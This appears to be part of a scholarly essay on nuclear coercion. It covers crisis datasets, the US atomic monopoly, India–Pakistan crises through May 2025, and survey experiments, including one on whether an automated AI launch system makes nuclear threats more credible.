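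Studies of crises, by contrast, have linked nuclear superiority to victory. When Kroenig extended his 2013 analysis to 709 crisis pairs, including states without nuclear weapons, superiority still predicted victory. *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) had already found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail over non-nuclear opponents in ICB crises from 1945 to 2000. Beardsley and Asal also expected those crises to be much shorter than crises between two non-nuclear states.

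This result was not obvious in advance. Beardsley and Asal assumed that a government gives way more readily, and sooner, when it expects a crisis to do it more harm. Nuclear weapons make all-out war more harmful but also less likely, so they could raise or lower the expected harm. If they made such a war ten times as harmful and a tenth as likely, the expected harm wouldn't change.

Nuclear states also did better against non-nuclear opponents than against each other, partly because two nuclear states in the same crisis can rarely both win, which lowers their average. Kroenig's 26 pairs of nuclear states produced only 18 wins out of a possible 52.

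### Winning after the threat has failed

Crisis datasets count victories won by force as successes, but Sechser and Fuhrmann don't. This difference explains much of the disagreement among the findings here, because states with a nuclear monopoly often won by fighting after their threats had failed.

| Demand | Did the target comply without force? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Britain to Argentina, 1982: leave the Falklands | No | Britain retook the islands |
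| United States to Panama, 1989: remove Manuel Noriega | No | The United States invaded and captured him |
| United States and Britain to Iraq, 1990: leave Kuwait | No | A coalition drove the Iraqi army out |
| United States, Britain and France to Serbia, 1998: stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo | No | NATO bombed Serbia in 1999, and Serbian forces left Kosovo |
| United States and Britain to Afghanistan, 2001: hand over al-Qaeda's leaders | No | They overthrew the Taliban, but Osama bin Laden escaped |

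The top four demands count as seven of the monopolists' failures because allies made some of them jointly. Counting those seven as successes would double the monopolists' success rate to 32 percent. Applying the same rule to other challengers would raise their rate too, since states without nuclear weapons also win wars after their threats fail.

The contribution of nuclear weapons to those victories is harder to determine. Downes and Glaser find a nuclear compellent threat in only about 6 percent of the cases in Beardsley and Asal's study, which would be about five of 79 pairs. Sechser and Fuhrmann know of no senior American official who suggested using nuclear weapons over Kosovo. Some British forces took nuclear weapons to the South Atlantic in 1982, but Argentina still refused to leave the Falklands. Conventional superiority is a simpler explanation for the victories, though one can argue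 that nuclear weapons discouraged the targets from escalating even without an explicit threat.

Force didn't always work for nuclear states either. Perkovich reports that Sechser and Fuhrmann's book covers 23 military confrontations in seven territorial disputes from 1945 to 1995, and that 70 percent of them produced no major territorial gain.

### The American monopoly, 1945–49

Between July 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. These years are the nearest precedent for a large, temporary lead in AI, but they are missing from the threat statistics because the lists in *Standoffs* contain no American threat before 1961.

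American leaders hoped at first that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. In May 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson compared it in his diary to a master card. That September, Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London expecting the bomb to strengthen his position. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about the bomb and refused to give way over Romania and Bulgaria, and the meeting ended without agreement.

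The Soviet Union withdrew its troops from northern Iran in the spring of 1946, after missing the agreed deadline. Perkovich points out that Truman never issued the ultimatum that is supposed to have caused this. Washington had protested and backed Iran's complaint at the United Nations. The Iranian prime minister had also promised Moscow an oil concession, which Iran's parliament rejected in 1947, after the troops had left.

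The US nuclear monopoly made no visible difference in eastern Europe. Soviet-backed Communists rigged the Polish election of January 1947 and took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The United States objected but didn't threaten force.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin. Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain. The public associated B-29s with Hiroshima, but these weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. Soviet forces left the transport planes alone, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Downes and Glaser classify this case as deterrence. If the bomb had any effect, it probably helped keep the air route open, while the airlift defeated the blockade.

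Historians disagree about what to conclude from these events, partly because the American monopoly was weaker than it sounds. In 1948 the United States had 110 nuclear weapons, which crews would have had to assemble before use, and only about thirty bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not force a surrender by itself or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

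It was also unclear whether Truman would use the bomb again. During the Berlin blockade he told officials that the bomb killed women and children and that they couldn't treat it like an ordinary weapon.

Soviet leaders also had good reason to hide their fear. In 1946 Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, but he had already ordered a crash programme to build one. The historian David Holloway argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he didn't want to look intimidated. If Holloway is right, historians will find more evidence of Soviet restraint than of Soviet concessions. But it is hard to attribute that restraint to the bomb, because the Soviet Union had just lost more than twenty million people in a war and had reason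 enough to avoid another.

In these years, the United States did not gain large concessions from its nuclear monopoly alone. It never issued Moscow an atomic ultimatum, so the record doesn't show whether one would have worked.

### Doubts about whether the strong state will act

A very strong state can make threats with little effort or risk, which makes them less informative. The United States can send an aircraft carrier to a dispute it hardly cares about. The target already knew that the United States was powerful, and it learns little from the carrier about how much Americans would sacrifice to get their way. A weak state that mobilises against a stronger neighbour takes a serious risk, so its threat is better evidence that it cares.

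Because a target expects a challenger to use conventional forces if they would be enough, a nuclear monopoly should add least when its owner is also far stronger in other ways. Downes and Glaser give Japan in 1945 as an example of the opposite situation. The United States was winning the conventional war, but finishing it might have meant a very costly invasion, so the threat to keep dropping atomic bombs was believable. (It had also just dropped one.)

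President Nixon's attempt to end the Vietnam War in 1969 was much less convincing. He wrote privately to the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, warning of forceful measures unless there was a breakthrough by 1 November. When Ho rebuffed him, Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for more than two weeks, with armed B-52s circling over the Arctic, hoping that Moscow would press Hanoi. But he wanted to keep the alert secret from the American public, and Downes and Glaser write that he limited it so much that it looked like a bluff. He also failed to link it clearly to his demand, so Soviet leaders had to guess its purpose.

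In January 1968, North Korea seized the Pueblo, an American intelligence ship with more than eighty men on board. The United States had good reasons not to fight over it. It was already at war in Vietnam, and North Korea had defence treaties with both China and the Soviet Union. The United States sent ships and aircraft to the region but, according to Downes and Glaser, made no nuclear threat. North Korea still has the ship, but it released the crew after eleven months, when an American general signed an apology that he had publicly disowned moments earlier.

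MCT counts this as a threat by a nuclear monopolist because North Korea had no nuclear weapons. But two of its allies did, so the monopoly was incomplete.

### Fear of further demands

A target can also refuse when it fully believes the threat. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) tried to explain why compellent threats often fail even though states usually make them against much weaker opponents. He argued that a target that gives in loses what was demanded and also gets a reputation for giving in. A challenger that understands this can ask for less or offer something in return, and the target will then comply. But he argued that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the damage to the target's reputation and to offer too little.

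Suppose a target would lose 10 by handing over a province and 15 by fighting a war that settled the dispute for good. If it expected no further demands, it should hand over the province. But if it thinks that giving in would lead to a second demand of the same size with probability r, it expects to lose 10 + 10r by giving in, so it should fight if r is above 0.5. If the challenger offered compensation worth 6, the target would lose at most 14 by giving in, and it should accept even if it were sure of a second demand. A challenger that thinks only about the province would see no need to offer compensation.

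Greater strength has two opposite effects. If it raises the target's loss from war to 18, the target should fight only when r is above 0.8. But a state that can win wars easily can also make another demand later, so r may rise too. Strength makes the threat more effective only if the first effect is larger.

Sechser's example is the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. Stalin wanted land near Leningrad and a naval base at Hanko, and offered Finland a larger but less valuable piece of Soviet Karelia. Finland had fewer than four million people, but it refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. Finland lost more land in the war than Stalin had asked for, though it remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had agreed that autumn to host Soviet troops, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940.

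The Baltic cases support the idea that giving in can invite further demands. But they are also evidence that overwhelming force can compel, since all three governments gave in without a fight.

Kroenig objects that the MCT results, taken literally, make military weakness an asset. Sechser's argument partly resolves this objection, because strength can help a state punish or conquer its target while making its promises of restraint harder to believe. The other explanation, that strong states demand more, remains possible. Cases in which strong states made small demands would help to distinguish the two explanations. If targets refuse because they fear further demands, they should refuse some small demands too, and should be more willing to comply when the challenger can credibly promise not to demand more.

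*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that power makes a state's threats of punishment more believable but its promises of restraint less so, and that a powerful state therefore needs a reputation for restraint. A survey experiment, in which a nationally representative sample of Americans responded to a hypothetical coercive dispute with China, supported this argument. The results are useful evidence about how people judge a powerful rival's promises, but the United States is not a weak target, and survey respondents don't have to live with the consequences of their answers.

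### Stakes that favour the target

The weaker side may care more about the outcome. A challenger usually wants to gain something that the target wants to keep, and Perkovich cites psychological research showing that people are more motivated to avoid losses than to make gains.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's measure of stakes is crude, but it suggests that nuclear challengers often made less important demands. Of their demands, 51 percent concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for non-nuclear challengers. This is evidence against the idea that nuclear states made threats only when the stakes were highest, but it also suggests that they had less reason to run serious risks.

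Hostage cases are harder to fit into this explanation, because Sechser and Fuhrmann think the captives mattered much more to the United States than to the states holding them. In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the Mayaguez, with about forty crew. The United States bombed Cambodian targets and landed marines on an island where it wrongly thought the crew were. Cambodia released the crew the same day, but 41 American servicemen died in the operation. The threat failed by MCT's standard because the United States used force, although someone compiling a crisis dataset could reasonably code the outcome as a victory.

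Iran held American embassy staff for 444 days from November 1979. Ayatollah Khomeini's supporters were using the crisis to push aside more moderate politicians, so they had a strong reason to keep the hostages. An American rescue attempt failed in April 1980, and eight servicemen died. Iran released the hostages in January 1981 as part of a deal that unfroze Iranian assets. The United States could have done enormous damage to Iran at any point during the crisis, but a large attack might well have killed the hostages.

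## India and Pakistan from Kargil to 2025

India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since 1947, and both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. ORF America, a Washington think tank, counts six major crises between them since those tests. The warhead balance changed over these crises while the opponents stayed the same, and four of the six happened after the period covered by the data in the 2013 articles.

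In nearly all of Kroenig's cases, the side with more warheads also had the stronger conventional forces. In this series, by contrast, India spends about eight times as much on its military as Pakistan does, but for much of the period it had no clear lead in warheads and at times had fewer.

Kargil began with a Pakistani incursion, and the other five crises began with militant attacks in India or Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed the attacks on groups based in Pakistan and accused the Pakistani state of backing them, which Pakistan denies.

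The warhead figures in the table are estimates from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for 2001–02 and from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) for later years. The Line of Control is the military boundary that divides Kashmir.

| Crisis | Warheads, India : Pakistan | India's main demand | Force used | How it ended | Who could claim success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
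| Kargil, 1999 | Almost 3 : 1 (Kroenig); other estimates overlap | Withdraw across the Line of Control | Ground fighting and Indian air strikes | Pakistan withdrew | India |
| 2001–02 | 30–35 : 24–48 | Hand over suspects, suppress militant groups | Indian mobilisation, no invasion | Pakistani promises, then both armies stood down | India in part; Pakistan avoided a war |
| Mumbai, 2008 | 60–70 : 60 | Hand over suspects, act against the group responsible | None | Pakistan made arrests but handed nobody over | Neither clearly |
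| Uri, 2016 | 100–120 : 110–130 | Stop supporting militants | Indian ground raids across the line | Pakistan denied that the raids had happened | Both |
| Pulwama, 2019 | 130–140 : 150–160 | Stop supporting militants | Air strikes by both sides | Pakistan returned a captured Indian pilot | Both |
| May 2025 | 180 : 170 | Stop supporting militants | Missiles, drones and artillery | Ceasefire after four days | Both |

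India used more force over time, though its share of the two countries' warheads barely changed. It held back in 2001–02 and 2008, when the arsenals were roughly equal. It sent troops across the Line of Control in 2016 and bombed undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019, when Pakistan probably had slightly more warheads. By Kroenig's simpler measure, India regained superiority before 2025, but its share of the combined total rose only from about 47 to 51 percent. Such a small change can't plausibly explain why India went from one air strike in 2019 to four days of attacks in 2025.

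### Kargil, 1999

In the spring of 1999 Pakistani soldiers and guerrillas occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control, near the town of Kargil. India's first attempts to remove them failed, and on 26 May it began an air and ground campaign. By early July Pakistan was close to losing the battle. Its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington, where President Clinton told him to withdraw unconditionally. Sharif publicly called for the withdrawal on 12 July.

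Kroenig thinks India's nuclear superiority helped it win the Kargil War. He cites Pakistan's decision to back down and Indian officials' statements after the war that a nuclear exchange would have hurt Pakistan more. But India had about a billion people and Pakistan about 140 million, so the officials could have said the same even if the arsenals had been equal. They also had an obvious reason to say it in public, whatever they had thought during the fighting.

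It isn't certain that India was ahead. Experts disagreed at the time about how much fissile material each country had and whether India's hydrogen bomb had worked properly. Kroenig accepts that the exact balance is hard to know.

The clearest evidence of nuclear influence is that Pakistan's weapons restrained India during the 1999 Kargil war. India had crossed the border with little hesitation in 1965 and 1971. This time the government ordered its forces to stay on their side of the Line of Control, although attacking Pakistani supply routes across it would have made the fighting easier and saved Indian lives. When the army chief, General Ved Malik, told Prime Minister Vajpayee that he might have to open a second front, Vajpayee answered that Pakistan had a nuclear bomb. Brajesh Mishra, Vajpayee's national security adviser, later said that crossing the line would have risked nuclear use.

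India's restraint means that it won while avoiding the kind of pressure through which nuclear superiority is supposed to work. Bell and Macdonald reach a similar conclusion from their framework, in which the nuclear balance matters at Kargil only if the fighting comes close to nuclear use. The restraint doesn't contradict Kroenig's theory, however, since a state with a higher tolerance for risk may still be frightened.

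Three other advantages were on India's side:

- It was winning the conventional battle before Sharif went to Washington.
- The United States was pressing Pakistan, not India, to give way.
- India was asking Pakistan to restore a line that both countries had respected for years.

The third advantage helps explain the second, because Washington treated Pakistan as the side that had broken the status quo. All three favored the same outcome, so Kargil can't show how much each contributed. Pakistan was nonetheless willing to start a crisis with few warheads, and possibly far fewer than India had.

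The MCT dataset does not include Kargil among its threats between nuclear powers. India demanded that Pakistan withdraw, but the two armies were soon fighting, and the dataset excludes threats between states already at war.

### The standoff of 2001–02

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty suspects and shut down the groups it held responsible, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Muhammad. It also moved about half a million troops towards the border. On 12 January 2002 Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, banned both groups and promised that nobody would use Pakistani soil for terrorism, but he refused to hand over Pakistani citizens.

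The crisis escalated again on 14 May, when gunmen killed more than thirty people at an Indian army camp in Kaluchak, many of them soldiers' relatives. India prepared to attack, and Pakistan test-fired three ballistic missiles later that month. In June the American deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, obtained Musharraf's promise to permanently stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir. India began withdrawing its troops in October.

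Kroenig counts this as an Indian victory, and MCT counts the Indian threat as a failure. Each score makes sense under its own rules. India got Pakistan to ban the two groups publicly, disown terrorism in a speech and, later, make a promise to the United States. If India's basic goal was to force Pakistan to change its declared policy, it succeeded. MCT's score depends on whether Pakistan suppressed the groups, as India had demanded. Pakistan detained many militants but released most of them, and the banned organisations reappeared under new names.

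The coding also depends on when the coder judges the outcome. In late January, India seemed to have won a large concession without a war, but after Kaluchak that concession looked much less valuable.

Neither score shows what the nuclear balance contributed. The estimates of 30–35 Indian and 24–48 Pakistani warheads allow either country to have been ahead. This uncertainty affects Kroenig's whole dataset, because Kargil and 2001–02 are two of the thirteen pairs in which only the superior side won. Treating neither country as superior leaves a split of 11 to 3, with a p-value of 0.057. If Pakistan had more warheads in both crises, the split becomes 11 to 5 and the p-value rises to 0.21. (These calculations use the same coin-toss test as before and don't appear in Kroenig's article.)

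### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, a 1960 agreement on sharing the rivers that irrigate much of Pakistan. Pakistan denied involvement, called the attack a false flag operation and offered to join an investigation. It warned that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

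The political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructed the fighting from official statements, news reports and satellite images in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). McClafferty's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026) added interviews with thirty experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from both countries. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

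| Time | India | Pakistan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 7 May | Struck nine sites that it called terrorist camps | Shot down several Indian aircraft | |
| Night of 7–8 May | | Sent drones and missiles at fifteen places, according to India; Pakistan denied it | |
| 8 May | Attacked air defence radars, including one in Lahore | Said it had shot down the Indian drones | Vice President Vance called the war "none of our business" |
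| Night of 8–9 May | Attacked more air defence sites | Sent a larger wave of drones, according to India | |
| 9 May | | Rejected calls to de-escalate | Vance phoned Prime Minister Modi |
| Night of 9–10 May | Struck at least eleven military sites | Fired drones and ballistic missiles at Indian bases | Secretary of State Rubio pressed both sides to stop |
| 10 May | Accepted a ceasefire | Asked for talks and accepted a ceasefire | President Trump announced the ceasefire |

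The first strikes included targets in Muridke and Bahawalpur, cities deep in Pakistani Punjab, a province India had not attacked since the 1971 war. India avoided military targets that morning and said it would stop if Pakistan didn't respond. Leaving Pakistan's air defences alone put Indian aircraft at greater risk and may have contributed to India's losses. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six aircraft. The Stimson Center paper found supporting evidence for up to four, and NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* also gives four. India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, admitted on 31 May that India had lost aircraft but rejected the figure of six.

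Each side then saw the other as escalating. Pakistan publicly denied sending the first drones, so when India struck radars in response on 8 May, many Pakistanis saw an unprovoked attack on their largest cities. India described the same strikes as a proportionate reply.

The worst escalation came early on 10 May, and the order of events is still disputed. According to Indian reports, India intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile shortly after midnight, before its own main strikes. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that an Indian attack on the Nur Khan air base had left his country no choice but to retaliate (interview carried by BusinessWorld).

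By then India had done better in the fighting. Commercial satellite images confirm that its missiles damaged runways, hangars and other facilities at several Pakistani air bases. Pakistan also claimed major damage to Indian bases, but no images supported this when Clary wrote, and he thought that most of Pakistan's ballistic missiles had missed or been intercepted by Indian defences. Fewer than 200 people died on both sides combined, many of them in shelling along the Line of Control.

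### Nuclear signals and the ceasefire

Open nuclear signalling in the May 2025 crisis was milder than in many earlier crises between India and Pakistan. The main exception came at about 7:30 a.m. on 10 May, when Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. About three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled.

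Pakistani leaders could also have read the attack on Nur Khan as a threat to their ability to order nuclear retaliation, whether or not India meant it that way. The base is just over a mile from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India wasn't aiming at nuclear facilities, but one said the location showed that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. The claim that India hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills rests on unreliable videos, and the Indian Air Force denied it.

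American officials became worried before any of this happened. Vance phoned Modi at about 9:30 p.m. Indian time on 9 May after receiving what officials called alarming intelligence. Nobody has said publicly what it was, though *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that it concerned the launch of an Indian BrahMos cruise missile. Clary suggests that American officials might have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces. Because Vance called before the announcement about the National Command Authority, he can't have been responding to it, although it may have prompted a later conversation between Rubio and Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir.

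Rubio seems to have obtained Pakistan's agreement to a ceasefire on the morning of 10 May. Pakistan's director of military operations first tried to phone his Indian counterpart at 9:15 a.m. Indian time, and they agreed on terms at 3:30 p.m. Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did, and later said he had used trade as an inducement. India denied this and insisted that the two militaries had arranged the ceasefire directly. Rubio had also announced talks at a neutral site, which India denied agreeing to.

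Both governments declared victory. On 12 May Modi said that India would answer terrorist attacks on its own terms and would not tolerate nuclear blackmail. Four days later Pakistan's foreign ministry said that its counterstrikes had restored deterrence and ended any illusion of Indian conventional superiority.

Both claims have some basis. India struck across Pakistan and suffered little visible damage on the ground, while Pakistan shot down modern aircraft and kept fighting until both sides stopped. But each side also failed to prevent what it most wanted to avoid. India's strikes in 2016 and 2019 were meant to deter further attacks on Indians, but they did not prevent the attack at Pahalgam. Each round of Indian strikes was also larger than the last, despite the forces Pakistan maintained to deter them.

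### Adding the later crises to the record

ICB's current release ends in 2021, so it doesn't cover the May 2025 crisis. A coder could call the outcome a stalemate, since Pakistan made no new commitment about militant groups, or a success for both sides, since each said it had re-established deterrence. In MCT's terms, India's demand that Pakistan stop supporting terrorism would probably count as a failed compellent threat, if it was specific enough to count. India's offer on 7 May to stop its strikes if Pakistan didn't respond was an attempt at deterrence, and it failed within hours.

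If the four crises from 2008 to 2025 had no single winner, they don't change Kroenig's 13-to-3 split. If India won in 2016, 2019 and 2025, as many Indians believe, the split would become 14 to 5 and the p-value would rise from 0.02 to 0.06, because Pakistan was superior in 2016 and 2019 on SIPRI's figures. But that result would depend on leads of 5 to 15 percent in arsenals that outsiders can only estimate. Kroenig's theory makes no strong prediction about such small gaps, and a fair test would leave these crises out.

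Neither India nor Pakistan had a large nuclear lead in the later crises, so these crises can't show that such a lead is useless. They are evidence that a lot can change while the nuclear balance stays nearly level.

### Why India became more willing to use force

Conventional strength explains part of the pattern. In 2001–02 India's main option was a large invasion that took weeks to prepare, which gave Pakistan time to mobilise and the United States time to intervene. By 2025 India had cruise missiles, drones and better air defences, so it could strike Pakistan without sending soldiers across the international border. Neither side seems to have flown a manned aircraft into the other's airspace.

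Greater conventional strength can't be the whole explanation, because India was already stronger than Pakistan in 2008 and chose not to attack. Its foreign secretary at the time, Shivshankar Menon, later argued that restraint had won India more international help than a strike would have. By 2016 India had a new government with a different view of what force would achieve.

Brinkmanship theory makes it harder to explain why India took more forceful steps over time. Both arsenals grew several times over between 2002 and 2025, so a nuclear war would have become worse for both countries. In the earlier formula, if the payoff from disaster falls from −1,000 to −3,000, the risk of war that a state should accept drops from 2.0 to 0.7 percent. Either India's leaders had come to care much more about the dispute, or they thought each step carried less nuclear risk than before.

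McClafferty's interviews support the second explanation, at least for India. A former Indian military official said he had been confident that the strike near Nur Khan wouldn't lead to nuclear war, because such a war would be equally bad for both countries. She concludes that both sides thought they could control the escalation, and that this confidence encouraged bolder conventional attacks. Her interviewees spoke after the crisis had ended safely, so they may have sounded more confident than officials were at the time.

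Experience can also create too much of this confidence. All six crises ended without nuclear use, but that is weak evidence that the next one will too. If each had carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 74 percent chance that all six ended without it.

### Pakistan's threat of early use

Pakistan tries to make up for its weaker army by threatening to use nuclear weapons early in a war. Khalid Kidwai, who long ran its nuclear planning, has said it might use them if India conquered much of its territory, destroyed much of its armed forces, strangled its economy or caused large-scale internal unrest. After 2002 India worked on plans for faster, more limited ground attacks. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a short-range missile meant to convince India that even a limited invasion could provoke a nuclear strike.

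Pakistan's nuclear threat probably deters an Indian ground invasion. India stayed on its side of the Line of Control at Kargil, didn't invade in 2002 and, in 2025, avoided army movements that threatened a cross-border attack. It could have had other reasons, such as American pressure and a wish to avoid a long war, but the testimony from Kargil shows that its leaders took the nuclear danger seriously.

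The same threat hasn't deterred raids and missile strikes, because killing a few dozen people or damaging a runway falls far short of Kidwai's conditions. Many of the Pakistani experts McClafferty cites deny that there is a safe space for conventional attacks below the nuclear threshold. India has nonetheless acted as if there were one, and has attacked a wider range of targets in each crisis since 2016.

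Pakistan needs only enough weapons that would survive an attack, and enough doubt about when it would use them, to make an invasion look too dangerous. It doesn't need more warheads than India, and a country with a much smaller arsenal than India's could in principle do the same.

Early use also affects third parties. If Pakistan raises the apparent danger of nuclear war, it may frighten Washington as much as New Delhi. According to the Stimson Center paper, Pakistan seems to have aimed some earlier nuclear signals mainly at the Americans. The two-player brinkmanship game does not include an outsider who can press one side to give way or offer both a way out.

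American involvement doesn't reliably favour the state that raises the danger. In 1999 Clinton pushed Pakistan back across the Line of Control and gave it little in return. In 2025 Rubio offered Pakistan help in starting talks, but India then refused to accept talks as part of the bargain. The difference may have less to do with the nuclear balance than with the status quo, since Pakistan clearly had to leave territory it had seized in 1999, while both countries could just stop firing in 2025.

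Resolve is the hardest explanation to test. Pakistan was willing to start the Kargil crisis and still lost it, which suggests that willingness to take risks wasn't enough to overcome a conventional defeat. In 2025 both governments faced strong public pressure to respond, and each wanted to strike last before stopping. An observer could judge either country more resolved, depending on whether they gave more weight to India's larger strikes or to Pakistan's decision to retaliate.

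### After the ceasefire

In the newsletter *On the Horizon*, safehousebriefing (2026) argues that the May 2025 fighting probably reinforced India's belief that it can punish Pakistan without a nuclear war, and Pakistan's belief that India must see nuclear danger early in any conflict. If both act on those beliefs, India will start the next crisis with heavier attacks and Pakistan will respond sooner.

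India's nuclear forces have also changed. Republic World's *India Targeted Pakistani Air and Missile Bases Linked to Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure* (2026) reports SIPRI's latest estimates of 190 Indian and 170 Pakistani warheads. According to Dawn's *Strategic sanity* (2026), SIPRI thinks twelve of India's are now on a submarine on patrol. India used to keep its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Those twelve may matter more than the extra ten in the total, because they would be harder for an enemy to destroy. They are also harder for New Delhi to control directly during a crisis.

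By late November 2026, there was no clear sign of another crisis on the scale of May 2025. Relations remained very poor, with no direct trade, reduced diplomatic missions and, according to Dawn, frequent armed hostilities. In *War is not an option* (Geo News, 21 November 2026), the former Pakistani diplomat Munir Akram accused India of creating conditions that could trigger another conflict.

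## Experiments with citizens, officials and simulated crises

Experiments can vary the number of warheads in an imagined crisis. Nobody can do this with a real one, such as by rerunning the Kargil crisis with fewer Indian warheads to see whether Pakistan would still have withdrawn. A researcher writes two versions of a short crisis description, one giving the opponent 300 warheads and the other 3,000, and a computer randomly assigns one to each respondent. With enough respondents, the two groups will be similar in everything else, including their politics and willingness to take risks, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the warheads.

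Sample size is also less of a problem in experiments than it was for Kroenig, who couldn't add to his 26 confrontations. With 400 people in each group, a researcher would detect a difference of ten percentage points about 80 percent of the time, and could recruit more people to detect smaller differences.

An experiment also avoids the selection problem. Nobody can back out before the threat is made, so timid and determined participants both have to respond to it.

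Researchers control what people read, but not what they infer from it. Someone who reads that a country has 3,000 warheads may also assume that it has a large army. Researchers usually address this by describing the army, the economy and the leader in the same words in both versions.

A more serious weakness is that survey respondents answer in a few minutes and endanger no one if they choose badly. Kennedy knew during the Cuban missile crisis that a mistake could kill millions of people.

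The main experiments on nuclear threats have varied how explicit a threat is, whether a person or a machine controls the weapons, and how many citizens support a nuclear strike. They have not varied the nuclear balance, so they test parts of the reasoning behind nuclear coercion but don't directly test whether superiority helps.

### Whether voters punish a bluff

In 2000 the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that vague American nuclear threats could create a "commitment trap". If a president hinted at nuclear retaliation for a chemical attack and the attack came anyway, he might feel forced to use nuclear weapons to avoid looking weak.

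In *The "Commitment Trap" Revisited*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) gave 1,000 US citizens a scenario in which an American president tries and fails to deter North Korea from using chemical weapons. Respondents disapproved when the president backed down after an explicit nuclear threat, but not when he backed down after an ambiguous one.

In the resolve formula, this disapproval lowers the payoff from submitting. If an explicit threat changes that payoff from −10 to −15 in the original example, the risk of war that the state tolerates rises from 2.0 to 2.5 percent. Cutting the state's losses in a nuclear war by about a fifth would have the same effect. A public statement could therefore raise resolve as much as a large and expensive improvement in nuclear forces.

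But Smetana and colleagues found that ordering nuclear strikes reduced support for the president more than getting caught bluffing did. Neither kind of threat made respondents more willing to use nuclear weapons. A president who cared only about public opinion would back down, and an opponent who knew this would have less reason to believe even an explicit threat. The loss of support from backing down could still matter in brinkmanship, where a president raises the risk of an accident without having to order a strike.

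### A Russian threat over Estonia

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) examines whether a nuclear threat is more credible to its target when a machine would carry it out. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker.

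The argument for automation comes from Schelling's game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. A leader may hesitate to start a nuclear war, but a computer follows its instructions regardless of the consequences unless it is programmed to take them into account. Automation would therefore make nuclear use more likely if the target defied the threat, even if the arsenal stayed the same size.

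Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. All respondents first read that Vladimir Putin had publicly warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. The warning was ambiguous because it didn't mention nuclear weapons, though respondents knew Russia had many. They then read a second version, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used them. In one variant Putin would make the final decision, and in the other an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically.

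The first sample was 800 UK citizens, surveyed in September 2023. After the ambiguous warning, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent.

Respondents who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and they rated accidental nuclear use about 13 points more likely. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 percent of the other group.

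The wording may have exaggerated these differences, because a sentence in the automated version stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart in the other version before surveying about 1,060 more citizens in February 2024. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

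In October 2024 they gave the revised scenario to 117 British members of Parliament (MPs). Each MP read all three kinds of threat, with the ambiguous one first and the explicit ones in random order.

| MPs' average answer | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
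| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Explicit threats again had an effect, but a much smaller one. Automation didn't make the threat significantly more credible to MPs, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the system was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or that they thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down to a machine. The difference could also be due to chance. On the full seven-point scale, the difference between the two explicit threats had a p-value of about 0.04, apparently from a test that looked only for an effect in the predicted direction. A test for effects in both directions would give about 0.08.

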